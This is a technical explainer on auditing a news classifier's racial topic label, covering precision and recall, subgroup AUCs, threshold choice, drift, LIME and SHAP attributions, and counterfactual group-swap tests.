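Precision is 84 / 120 = 70 percent. Recall is 84 / (84 + 50 + 38) = 49 percent, but this figure is uncertain because 38 of the estimated articles are extrapolated from only two that the coders found in the bottom row. The 95 percent confidence interval for that row runs from about 5 articles to 135, and that range alone puts recall between 31 and 61 percent. If the coders read more articles, most of them should therefore be ones with low scores.

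The auditor should then calculate precision and recall separately for each outlet and year. An overall recall of 49 percent could combine 70 percent at one broadcaster with 30 percent at another. Anyone who used the label to compare the two broadcasters' coverage would then report a difference that came from the classifier.

### How hard it is to filter text for race

Hemmatian and colleagues' experience shows why an auditor should keep checking after a good first result. Their corpus, ISAAC, contains more than 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 that the team selected as relevant to six social distinctions, including race (white versus Black). The team first searched for posts containing keywords such as "black", then used a classifier to remove the irrelevant ones. The classifier was a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on about 1,500 posts that people had rated.

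On 150 held-out posts, the race classifier had a precision and a recall of 81 percent each, so about a fifth of the posts it kept should have been irrelevant. But when people read 200 of the comments that passed the filter, they found 51 percent irrelevant, which is a precision of 49 percent. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap. The reported held-out figures are consistent with 30 correct posts out of 37, which gives a 95 percent interval for precision of roughly 65 to 92 percent.

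The team then wrote patterns to remove phrases such as "black-and-white" and names such as that of the *Breaking Bad* character Walter White. In new samples of 100 comments, the irrelevant share was 31 percent after the first set of patterns and 41 percent after the second, a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small. The share fell to 6.7 percent only after they retrained the classifier on more rated posts and made it stricter. In the final audit of 150 comments, 8.0 percent were irrelevant if a comment needed approval from both raters, and 5.3 percent if it needed approval from only one.

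The raters' instructions counted a post as relevant if it referred to someone as white or Black "even in passing". Spotting a mention takes less judgement than deciding whether Black people are the focus of an article. News articles may be easier to classify than Reddit comments because they are longer and more carefully edited, but the audited classifier never had a round of correction like ISAAC's.

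### Comparing rankings across groups of articles

Precision and recall depend on the threshold. To compare a classifier's performance across groups without choosing a threshold, an auditor can use the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen article that deserves the label scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. An AUC of 1 means that every article that deserves the label scores higher than every article that doesn't, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

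A single AUC for all articles can hide a problem with one group of them. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed three, which compare a subgroup with all the other examples, called the background:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares deserving and undeserving articles within the subgroup.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares deserving articles from the background with undeserving ones from the subgroup. A low value warns of false positives in the subgroup.
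- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares undeserving articles from the background with deserving ones from the subgroup. A low value warns of false negatives in the subgroup.

A subgroup of articles about racism against people who are not Black could test the racism hypothesis. The audit's six scores are far too few to measure anything, but they can illustrate the BPSN calculation. The four Black Lives Matter stories should get the label and the two stories about anti-Asian hate should not, so there are eight pairs with one story of each kind. Three of the Black Lives Matter stories scored 0.65 or more and rank above both anti-Asian hate stories, which gives six correct pairs. The "BLM" story scored 0.02 and ranks below both, so the BPSN AUC is 6/8, or 0.75.

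Borkan and colleagues developed these measures for classifiers that detect toxic comments. They tested an early version of Google's Perspective classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences. For sentences containing "gay", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it distinguished toxic from harmless ones well. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.57, because harmless sentences with "gay" scored nearly as high as toxic sentences without it. After the developers added harmless training examples with such words, a later version reached 0.84. The later version did no better on short real comments about Black or Asian people, groups for which the developers had added no such examples.

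Another of their measures fits the question about Black media better. The positive average equality gap uses only deserving articles:

gap = 1/2 − P(a background article scores higher than a subgroup article)

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no difference. Suppose an auditor compared only articles about Black people and found that the article from a national outlet scored higher than the one from a Black outlet in 70 percent of pairs. The gap would be −0.2, and the recipes and match reports in the Black outlets could not explain it.

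These measures have limits of their own. Borkan and colleagues point out that they assume reliable human judgements, which aboutness may not allow. A high AUC can also coexist with poor labels when the subject is rare. Suppose a threshold catches 80 percent of deserving articles and wrongly labels 5 percent of the others, which would be a respectable result. If 1.2 percent of articles deserve the label, precision is:

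(0.8 × 0.012) / (0.8 × 0.012 + 0.05 × 0.988) = 16%

An auditor therefore needs the AUCs to compare groups of articles, and precision at the actual threshold to find out what users will see.

### Choosing a threshold

Bhargava and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can strongly affect results on new articles. A threshold also implies a view about which errors are worse. If a wrong label costs w and a missing one costs m, showing a label with probability s of being right is worthwhile when s × m is greater than (1 − s) × w. The best threshold is therefore:

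threshold = w / (w + m)

Using the audit's threshold of 0.2 means treating a missing label as four times as bad as a wrong one. That may suit a researcher who will read the labelled articles and discard the mistakes. An editor who thinks publishing a wrong racial label is four times as bad as omitting a right one should use 0.8. Hemmatian and colleagues chose 0.6 for their race filter and also penalised false positives more heavily in training. On the original 150 posts, precision rose from 81 to 100 percent and recall fell from 81 to 76 percent. The 100 percent figure is based on about 28 posts, so the true precision could be as low as 88 percent.

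The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20 percent of articles with a score of 0.2 deserve the label. Scores that are calibrated on Times articles from before 2007 may not be calibrated on new articles or other outlets, so the auditor has to check them against coded articles from each.

Among the audit's six hand-picked stories, a threshold of 0.4 would have removed the wrong label from the Fox News story about anti-Asian hate and kept the three correct labels. The "BLM" story scored 0.02, too low for any practical threshold to label it. A threshold chosen to suit these six stories may not work as well on others, so an auditor should choose it on one sample of articles and measure the errors on another. Raising the threshold would probably remove the largest share of labels from Black media, whose labelled articles had the lowest scores.

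### Drift as language changes

Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated, because the articles change while the classifier's weights do not. *HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful vocabulary over more than a century, cites earlier studies in which hate-speech classifiers performed much worse on text from a distant period, and offers a dictionary of changing word senses as a remedy. *HistoRAG* (2026) measured a similar effect in a search tool for historical articles in German. When the query used computing terms from the 1960s, such as "Lochkarte" (punch card), 48 percent of the results came from that decade. The tool tended to return articles from the period whose vocabulary the query used, even though the subject appeared in all three decades tested.

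The audited classifier has the same weakness if it depends on the group names and phrases of 1987 to 2007. A story about Black voters that says "blacks" could score higher than an equally relevant one that says "Black people", and the first wording would be more common in older archives. A researcher who used the label to chart coverage from 1990 to 2026 might then see a decline caused partly by changing vocabulary.

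There is no known way to correct for such changes without newer articles. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested whether they could prepare a model for future text by projecting its weights forward from its past versions, or by averaging those versions. No method was consistently better than using the most recent model. Shrinking the latest model's weights helped it to predict and summarise news text, but made it worse at the other tasks, including predicting the tags of news articles. In one comparison, a language model trained once, in January 2012, had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) up to 30 percent higher on later news than one that the researchers updated every month.

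To keep the classifier accurate, the auditor can code a new sample of articles every year or so and retrain it when precision or recall falls. The timing of a change in scores can also help identify its cause. Many newspapers began to capitalise "Black" in the summer of 2020, so a sudden change in the scores of comparable articles between 2019 and 2021 would suggest that the classifier is sensitive to the capital letter, provided the auditor separates out stories about that summer's protests. A gradual decline from 2007 would point to broader changes in how journalists write about Black people.

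## Which words drive a prediction

A score gives the strength of a prediction but not the reason for it, so Bhargava and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to estimate which words had led the classifier to apply the "blacks" label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME estimates how much each word pushed one prediction up or down, which is called a word attribution. It changes the text many times, records the new scores and infers from them which words mattered, without looking inside the classifier.

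### How LIME works

LIME makes altered copies of an article by deleting words at random, and the classifier scores each copy. For each copy, the standard software first draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, then picks the words and removes every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*).

Copies that have lost fewer words count for more, because LIME tries to describe how the classifier behaves near the original article. With the default settings, and t as the share of distinct words deleted:

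closeness = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 0.125)

A copy missing a quarter of the words has a closeness of 0.87, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has 0.02.

LIME then looks for a simple model, g, that imitates the classifier, f, on these copies. The model is linear: it adds a fixed weight for each word still present. LIME picks the g that minimises:

Σ closeness × (f(copy) − g(copy))² + Ω(g)

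Ω is a penalty for complexity. It keeps the explanation short, for instance by limiting it to ten words.

The table shows the calculation for the sentence "Mayor condemns racism", with invented scores for the "blacks" label. It omits the empty copy, whose closeness is almost zero.

| Copy | Closeness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor condemns racism | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| condemns racism | 0.76 | 0.38 |
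| Mayor racism | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Mayor condemns | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| racism | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| condemns | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Mayor | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Without a complexity penalty, the best-fitting model is:

g = 0.03 − 0.02 × mayor + 0.04 × condemns + 0.30 × racism

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the whole sentence, g is 0.35, the same as the classifier's score, and nearly all of it comes from the word "racism".

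### The audit's influential words

Bhargava and colleagues had sampled 20 high-scoring articles from each of the four sets. They made 1,000 altered copies of each article, or 80,000 in total. For each set, they averaged the weights of the articles' ten strongest words and charted the ten most influential words.

The words "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" made the classifier more likely to apply the label. Terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ people did not appear. Bhargava and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the random samples may not have included these groups, the press may have written about them differently from how it wrote about Black Americans, or their concerns may not have been on the media's agenda between 1987 and 2007.

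The word "Jewish" may be missing from the chart simply because it didn't occur in the sampled articles, since LIME gives weights only to words in the article it is explaining. If 5 percent of a set's high-scoring articles contained the word, a random sample of 20 would miss it 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Even if the word did occur, it would appear in the chart only if it was among the most heavily weighted words in its article and still ranked high enough after averaging. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about how the classifier treats it.

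The averages also depend on which articles they include, a choice that Bhargava and colleagues don't explain. Suppose "Tulsa" has a weight of 0.30 in one article, and "racism" has a weight of 0.10 in twelve. "Tulsa" ranks first if each average includes only the articles in which the word was influential (0.30 against 0.10), but "racism" ranks first if it includes all 20 articles (0.06 against 0.015). A chart that also gave the number of articles behind each bar would resolve this. As an alternative to random samples, Ribeiro and colleagues offer SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a small set of articles whose explanations are representative without repeating one another.

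### Why the signs are reversed

In the audit's chart, words with negative weights (green) push towards the "blacks" label, and words with positive weights (red) push away from it. LIME charts normally do the opposite, so anyone who misses the caption will conclude that "racism" makes the label less likely.

Bhargava and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but a default setting in the LIME software may have caused it. They treated the prediction as a choice between "blacks" and not "blacks", ignoring the other 599 labels. LIME numbers the possible outcomes from 0 and explains outcome 1 unless the user asks for another. If "blacks" was outcome 0, LIME would have explained the score for not "blacks", which is 1 minus the score for "blacks". Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's weights are linear in the model it explains, so each word's weight would keep its size but change sign. The weight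 of "racism" in the mayor example would go from 0.30 to −0.30.

The direction is easy to check. Deleting "racism" from a few high-scoring articles should lower their "blacks" scores if the caption is right.

### The "racism detector" reading

The influential words are the main support for the idea that the label works partly as a "racism detector". Further evidence is that the Fox News story about anti-Asian hate crossed the threshold and that "discrimination" often accompanied "blacks" in the training labels.

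In their conclusion, Bhargava and colleagues write that the label implies "any mention of the word 'racism' is somehow connected to Black people". LIME's weights support a narrower claim, that the word raised the score in articles that already scored high. In other articles, its effect depends on the rest of the text. Suppose "racism" adds 1 to z, the number that the network converts into a score. An article that would otherwise score 0.17 then scores 0.36 and gets the label, but one that would score 0.04 rises only to 0.10, which is too low for the label to be shown.

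The Fox News story scored 0.35, so the word decided whether it got the label only if removing the word would have lowered the score by more than 0.15. The audit doesn't give the size of that drop. Savage nevertheless wrote that the story got the label "simply because" it contained the word, while the paper's wording is "primarily".

The word "racism" can cause false positives even though, as the audit also concludes, the label is a poor detector of stories about racism and misses many of them. A useful detector would have to find stories about racism against any group, whatever words the reporter used, and the classifier missed CNN's story about anti-Asian discrimination.

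The word "women" does not fit well with the explanation that the classifier is picking up on racism. "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" are all common in stories that compare groups, such as a report on how many Black, Hispanic and female officers a police force has hired. The classifier may be responding to such comparisons as much as to racism. Scoring articles that compare groups without discussing racism, and articles about racism against a single group other than Black people, would help separate the two explanations.

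None of the five words relates to police, courts or poverty. LIME is poorly suited to testing the settings hypothesis, so the absence of such words is at most weak evidence against it.

### How words share credit

If a classifier gives a score of 0.4 to any article that contains "racism" or "discrimination", and 0 to all others, deleting just one of these words from an article that contains both doesn't change the score. LIME's random deletions sometimes remove both, so it detects an effect, but it splits it between the two words. For a long article, and with all the altered copies counting equally, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each word a weight of about 0.2, half of what it would get if the other were absent.

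The loss grows with the number of interchangeable words. With k of them, the same formulas give each word this share of the full effect:

share = 6 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

A police story may contain ten words like "officer", "arrest", "precinct" and "suspect". If any one of them were enough to produce the score of 0.4, each would get a weight of only 0.018. "Racism", with a weight of 0.1, would rank above all of them even though the police setting had four times the effect. A list of the ten strongest words therefore over-represents subjects that reporters describe with one or two distinctive words. An auditor could measure the effect of the setting by deleting all the police words together.

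LIME's weights can also mislead when words matter only in combination. If the score is 0.4 when "Black" and "police" are both present and 0 otherwise, each word gets a weight of about 0.2, the same as in the first example, where either word was enough. A large weight for "police" therefore doesn't show that police words would raise the score of a story with no Black people in it. Most articles with high "blacks" scores probably name the group, and in those articles LIME's weights can't show whether the police words would have had any effect without the name.

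### Selection, broken text and unstable results

All 80 articles had scores above the threshold, so the audit's averages don't explain the articles that the classifier missed. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation can be accurate for one article and similar ones but wrong for others. An auditor would need a separate sample to study the many articles from Black outlets that scored below 0.2.

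Even then, LIME would reveal little about very low scores. Deleting words from the Black Lives Matter story that scored 0.02 can lower its score by 0.02 at most. LIME also can't weight a word that isn't in the story, so it can't show that the story would have scored higher with "Black" in place of the acronym.

Another problem is that LIME deletes, on average, about half of an article's distinct words from each altered copy, which turns sentences into fragments. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary prose may give unreliable scores to such text. The audited classifier could react to the broken grammar if it reads words in order, but not if it simply averages word vectors.

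Mihaila and colleagues kept the words under test in place and had a large language model fill the gaps with other words. On sentences labelled for sentiment, the resulting attributions matched the words that people had marked as important with an AUC of 0.681. That was 34 percent higher than LIME's AUC, which was therefore about 0.51, barely better than chance. But they used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly, and an auditor is often most interested in the errors. A classifier that relies on a stereotype may also use words that no person would mark.

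LIME's results can change from one run to the next because the deletions are random. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs on a single prediction from breast cancer data, each with 1,000 altered examples, the same number as in the audit. Only three of the top five features appeared consistently. Results for news articles could be less stable, since LIME estimates a weight for every distinct word. For an article with 400 distinct words, that means estimating 400 weights from 1,000 scores. The software's default is 5,000 altered copies, which Mardaoui and Garreau used for reviews with only about 30 distinct words. In their mathematical guarantee, the required number of copies grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, but that is a worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

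How LIME defines closeness can also change a word's weight. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" in one text changed from negative to positive when they made LIME count distant copies more heavily. They know of no principled way to choose this setting.

Averaging scores between 0 and 1 also distorts how influential a word looks. Removing a word that adds 1 to z lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.27, but a score of 0.98 only to 0.95, so the word looks seven times as influential in the first article as in the second. An auditor can avoid this by having LIME explain z instead of the score. The audit doesn't report repeated LIME runs with different random deletions, which would show which words are stable, or how well the linear model fits, which the software provides.

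### SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP is another method that scores altered texts. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff fairly among the players. If an article's words are added back one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the change in score when it is added, averaged over every possible order. If the empty text in the mayor example scored 0.01, the values would be 0.31 for "racism", 0.04 for "condemns" and −0.01 for "mayor". They add up to 0.34, the difference between the scores of the full sentence and the empty text. LIME's weights don't necessarily add up to this difference. A real article has too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample, and it still has to score broken text.

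Integrated gradients works on the word vectors and deletes nothing. It starts from a blank input, often vectors made entirely of zeros, and moves in small steps towards the article's real vectors. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each word's vector, and then it adds up the results. For number i in the input, with x as the real value and x₀ as the blank one:

attribution = (x − x₀) × average of ∂f/∂x along the path

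A word's total is the sum over its 300 numbers. This method requires access to the network's internals, and its intermediate steps use vectors that don't correspond to any word.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes SHAP as rigorous but slow and LIME as faster but less precise. It places a version of integrated gradients between the two in how much computation it needs. SHAP's slowness would be less of an obstacle in an audit of 80 articles than in a study of thousands.

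### How faithful the explanations are

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it seems reasonable to a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually does. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes two common tests of faithfulness, which researchers usually calculate as:

comprehensiveness = score of the text − score without its top-ranked words

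sufficiency = score of the text − score of the top-ranked words alone

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

LIME does fairly well on these tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME and a version of SHAP on 100 texts with a small language model. Both consistently beat random rankings and the simpler method of deleting one word at a time. On a medical triage task, removing the words LIME ranked highest cut the predicted probability by 0.455 on average, a measure called comprehensiveness. However, the tests delete words, as LIME does, so they don't show how well LIME describes the model's behaviour on intact text.

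An explanation method's faithfulness also varies with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness by rank correlation on two tables of numbers. LIME reached 0.71 on housing data but 0.31 on wine quality, and SHAP fell from 0.63 to 0.29. An auditor therefore can't assume a method that worked on one classifier will work on another.

Attribution methods may recover the size of an effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with the attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients. The attributions correlated moderately with how much each feature mattered (about 0.26 to 0.28), but had no significant relation to whether it pushed the output up or down. These were internal features, not words, so the result is only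 a reason for caution about the audit's chart, which depends on direction.

In a test closer to the audit's purpose, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 variants of attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients but not LIME, on models that detect hate speech. For each text, the researchers replaced the group's name with another group's and checked whether the attribution for the original name predicted how much the model's output changed. The best methods, including simply deleting the name, predicted the change well. When the researchers used one method to flag half of a model's 4,000 predictions on texts about race, replacing the name changed the output by an average of 5.02 in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest.

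Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models, and no attribution method consistently matched measuring the changes directly on a small sample. A method's faithfulness also didn't determine how well it found biased predictions. For the "blacks" label, these results favour using attributions to pick out suspicious articles and then testing them directly.

Critics object that LIME assumes linear effects and independent words. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that LIME was useful "when validated against our domain knowledge" and was only one component of the audit. The second point is fair, because the training labels and the close reading also connect "blacks" with racism, and neither depends on LIME.

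Domain knowledge is a weaker safeguard, because it tests only whether an explanation is plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Someone who knew about religion would not have predicted this. The researchers confirmed the problem by counting how often "Posting" appeared in the training messages. It was in 22 percent of them, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The same count for "racism", "Hispanic" and "women" in the Times corpus would show whether the classifier could have learned to use those words from the labels.

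## Changing the group while keeping the story the same

A substitution test shows how an intact story would score if it were about a different group. The auditor changes only the group named in a text, or only the surrounding context, and records how the score changes. LIME can't show this because it deletes words at random.

If two versions of a story differ in a single phrase, that phrase must account for any change in the score, because the audited classifier always gives the same text the same score. Collecting more ordinary articles doesn't isolate the cause in this way. Stories about Black Americans and stories about Asian Americans usually describe different events in different places and quote different people, and any of these differences could explain why one set gets higher "blacks" scores.

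The closest Bhargava and colleagues came to a substitution test was comparing the Fox News and CNN stories about anti-Asian discrimination. Editing only the Fox News story and scoring it again would have told them more. Replacing "racism" with "hostility" would show how much the word "racism" contributed to the score, and replacing "Asian" with "Black" would show whether the group mattered. Rewording the accusation of racism, for instance as "attacks on people because of their ancestry", would show whether the label responds to the idea of racism or only to the word.

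### Two groups and two contexts

A fuller test varies the group and the context together. Take a report about tenants who complain about their landlord. In its four versions, the tenants are Black or Asian American, and the complaint is about racism or about broken heating. These "blacks" scores are invented:

| Tenants | Complaint about racism | Complaint about heating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.70 | 0.30 |
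| Asian American | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The group effect is the average difference between Black and Asian American tenants with the same complaint:

group effect = ((0.70 − 0.55) + (0.30 − 0.05)) / 2 = 0.20

The context effect is the average difference between the two complaints by the same tenants:

context effect = ((0.70 − 0.30) + (0.55 − 0.05)) / 2 = 0.45

A label that tracked the group would have a large group effect and a context effect near zero. Here, changing the complaint changes the score more than twice as much as changing the group does. Changing the threshold can't fix this. The story about anti-Asian racism scores higher than the story about Black tenants' heating, so any threshold low enough to label the heating story "blacks" would also give the racism story that label.

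The effects also overlap. Making the tenants Black adds 0.25 to the heating story but only 0.15 to the racism story, a difference that statisticians call an interaction. It is easier to interpret in z, the number behind the score, because z has no upper limit. The four invented scores correspond to:

z = −2.94 + 2.10 × name + 3.15 × context − 1.45 × name × context

Name is 1 if the tenants are Black, and context is 1 if they complain of racism. The coefficient on context is positive (3.15), so talk of racism raises the score even with no Black people in the story. The interaction coefficient is negative (−1.45), so each cue adds less when the other is present. Whether police words raise the score on their own could not be settled by the audit's close reading, but the same design with a police setting in place of racism would show whether they do.

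An audit needs more than two groups. The word attributions suggested that "Hispanic" raises the "blacks" score, so other versions of the story should make the tenants Hispanic, Jewish or white, and one should leave their race unstated. The auditor also needs to test an edit that shouldn't affect the score, such as moving the complaint from Tuesday to Thursday. If that edit changes the score by 0.05, a change of 0.05 from swapping the group is weak evidence that the classifier responds to the group.

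One story is also too few, because its wording may be unusual. If the differences between paired versions have a standard deviation of 0.15 across stories, estimating their average to within 0.03 takes about 96 stories:

(1.96 × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 96

The stories should cover many subjects, since 96 stories about tenants would show only how the label works on housing news. It also helps to count how often an edit moves a story across the threshold. In the example, with the threshold at 0.2, changing Black tenants to Asian American ones removes the label from the heating story but leaves it on the racism story.

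### Removing the group and keeping the setting

The reverse test removes every term for a racial group from a police or court story about Black people, so "two Black teenagers" becomes "two teenagers". If the settings hypothesis is right, the edited story should still score higher than similar stories from other parts of the newspaper.

Group terms are only the most obvious clue, so the auditor should remove clues in stages. In an invented example, a police story scores 0.60 as published and 0.26 without its group terms. After the auditor also replaces personal names, neighbourhoods and institutions such as historically Black colleges, it scores 0.18. Stories about schools and business that have gone through the same edits average 0.02. The setting effect is then:

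setting effect = 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16

The police setting alone gives a score just below the threshold, and the names and places raise it to 0.26, above the threshold. An auditor who stopped after changing the group terms would see only the 0.26 and might wrongly attribute the label to the setting alone. The school and business stories should also have originally been about Black people. Otherwise, any clue the auditor overlooked in the police stories would count as part of the setting effect.

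### From toxic comments to topic labels

The method has a longer history in research on toxic comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. The figures for "black" were much closer, at 0.7 and 0.6 percent.

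They put 51 identity terms into sentence templates, some friendly and some abusive, which produced 77,000 test sentences. For each term, they calculated the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that the classifier called toxic, and then added up how far the terms were from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |overall FPR − FPR for the term|

A sum of zero would mean that the classifier made this error equally often for every term. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data reduced the bias and barely changed performance on ordinary comments.

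Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared individual texts with their altered versions. For a text x and a classifier f, their measure is:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all altered versions x′

One toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. On short, harmless comments, swapping one identity term for another changed its score by 0.14 on average. Garg and colleagues penalised such gaps in training, which mostly helped with the 35 terms they trained on. The average gap fell to as little as 0.002 for those terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for terms left out of training.

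The "blacks" score should change when Black tenants become Asian American ones, and stay about the same when only their complaint changes. In toxicity research, a large gap between groups is treated as a warning because whether a comment is toxic usually shouldn't depend on the group it mentions. Applying the penalty from that research to group names would train a topic label not to respond to the group it is supposed to identify. For a topic label, the penalty should apply to score differences that appear when the context changes.

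Garg and colleagues also tried a remedy they called blindness, which is close to the reverse test. They replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, so a classifier trained on the result could no longer tell the groups apart. But the classifier learned to treat the placeholder itself as a sign of toxicity. The toxicity score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61, and the placeholder alone scored 0.54. An auditor running the reverse test should therefore replace group terms with ordinary words such as "residents", and try more than one.

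Later studies extended the method to personal names and longer texts. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports that toxicity scores for "I hate" followed by a celebrity's name ranged from 0.90 for Justin Timberlake to 0.69 for Rihanna. The sentence with Taylor Swift's name scored 0.74, so race alone doesn't explain the differences. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that earlier methods mostly dealt with short texts or texts with one identity term. A news story may call the same tenants "Black" in the headline and "African-American" further down. If the auditor changes only the headline, the edited story seems to involve two groups.

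### What a swap leaves unchanged

Some swaps make a story implausible. A history of segregation with "Asian American" in place of "Black" throughout would be false, and probably unlike anything in the training data, so its score would be hard to interpret. Garg and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring gaps only on texts of at most ten words, but news stories are too long for that. An auditor can instead choose stories in which several groups are plausible, such as a shop opening or a dispute over school buses, and ask readers who don't know which version is the original to flag any that seem odd. This test can't cover slavery or much of the civil rights movement, where no swap is plausible.

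Names can also signal race. If an auditor changes Black tenants called Jamal and Lakisha to Asian American tenants but keeps their names, the names still suggest that the tenants are Black, and the group effect looks too small. If the auditor changes the names too, the test measures the combined effect of the names and the group term. Running both tests separates the two effects.

There is good evidence that first names affect how current language models judge people. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, inserted different first names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the people in them. With names common among Black Americans, 18 of the 19 models were less likely to call the person self-disciplined, by 6 percentage points on average. The same number were more likely to call the person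 aggressive, but by only 1.2 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in just one model.

Dialect had a far larger effect. When Törnberg rewrote texts in African American Vernacular English without changing their content, the models were 77 percentage points less likely on average to call the tone professional. Quotations in a news story may therefore reveal a speaker's race more strongly than a name does, and an auditor running the reverse test has to paraphrase them too. These results come from questions about people's character and speech, so they don't show how much a name or a quotation would change the "blacks" score.

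A deeper objection is that groups aren't interchangeable. Most social scientists regard race as socially constructed, and it may make no sense to imagine changing a person's race while everything connected with it stays the same. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this argument and reply that they change words in a text, not anybody's identity. That is a good answer for an audit of software, because the classifier receives only the words, but a poor one for judging whether the Times treated Black and Asian American tenants equally. The edited text can't show how the Times would have covered the story if the tenants had belonged to the other group.

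History also affects which edited stories count as equivalent. Garg and colleagues note that "black power" and "white power" have very different meanings, although only one word changes. They call such pairs asymmetric and, where they can, don't require equal scores for them. Contexts are also asymmetric, since reports of racism against Black Americans may mention segregation, while reports of anti-Asian racism may mention the pandemic. If every original story concerned Black Americans, the Asian American versions would keep details from that coverage, and their scores might be too high. The auditor should start with stories about both groups and swap in each direction.

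### Finding contexts worth testing

An auditor can test only the contexts they think of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that searches for surface patterns a classifier might use, then checks whether the classifier uses them. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate samples.

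At this point, they are only correlations. One language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and another checks the edits. The system measures how the classifier's probability for the associated label changes:

Δp = probability after the edit − probability before the edit

A clearly negative average means that the classifier was relying on the pattern, or on something else that the edit removed.

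Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, one built on BERT, an early language model, and the other on its successor RoBERTa. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the BERT classifier used nine and the RoBERTa classifier six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by 10 in the training data, but neither classifier used it. So the strong correlation between the word "blacks" and the label does not prove that the audited classifier depends on the word.

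Their control experiment suggests how to check the name hypothesis. In data labelled for positive or negative sentiment, the system found words strongly associated with each label, and 13 of these patterns were common enough to test. Removing them while preserving the sentiment hardly changed the predictions, so the system classified none as shortcuts. The equivalent edit here would replace "blacks" with "Black people" or "African Americans". The story would still be about the same group, so if the label tracks the group, its score should be about the same for all three versions. A large drop in the score would support the name hypothesis.

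On the Times corpus, the system might propose patterns nobody had thought of, such as a street address near the word "precinct". But it would miss anything a simple line of code can't express, including an article's tone or general subject. Ravuru and Srivastava also warn that an edit can't hold every other property of a text constant. By default, the system removes all the verified patterns in a text together, so the measured change is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, so an auditor of racial labels should still have people read the edited stories.

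### The same sentence about seven groups

Measurement invariance is the requirement that a measure work the same way for every group. In symbols:

P(score | true amount, group) = P(score | true amount)

Two texts that contain the same amount of the thing being measured should be equally likely to get any given score, whichever group they concern. Without this property, called invariance, a difference in scores between groups may come from the measure itself.

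Wang and Song tested this in language models that detect hate speech. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test set, of which 325 were hateful and 96 harmless. Each template had a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The four models they tested each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the whole test set. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts.)

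For each group, they calculated an excess error:

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women and also misses the same sentence about two of the other six groups, the template adds 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, to the sum for women. Because the groups share every template, a group can't get a worse result merely because its sentences were harder.

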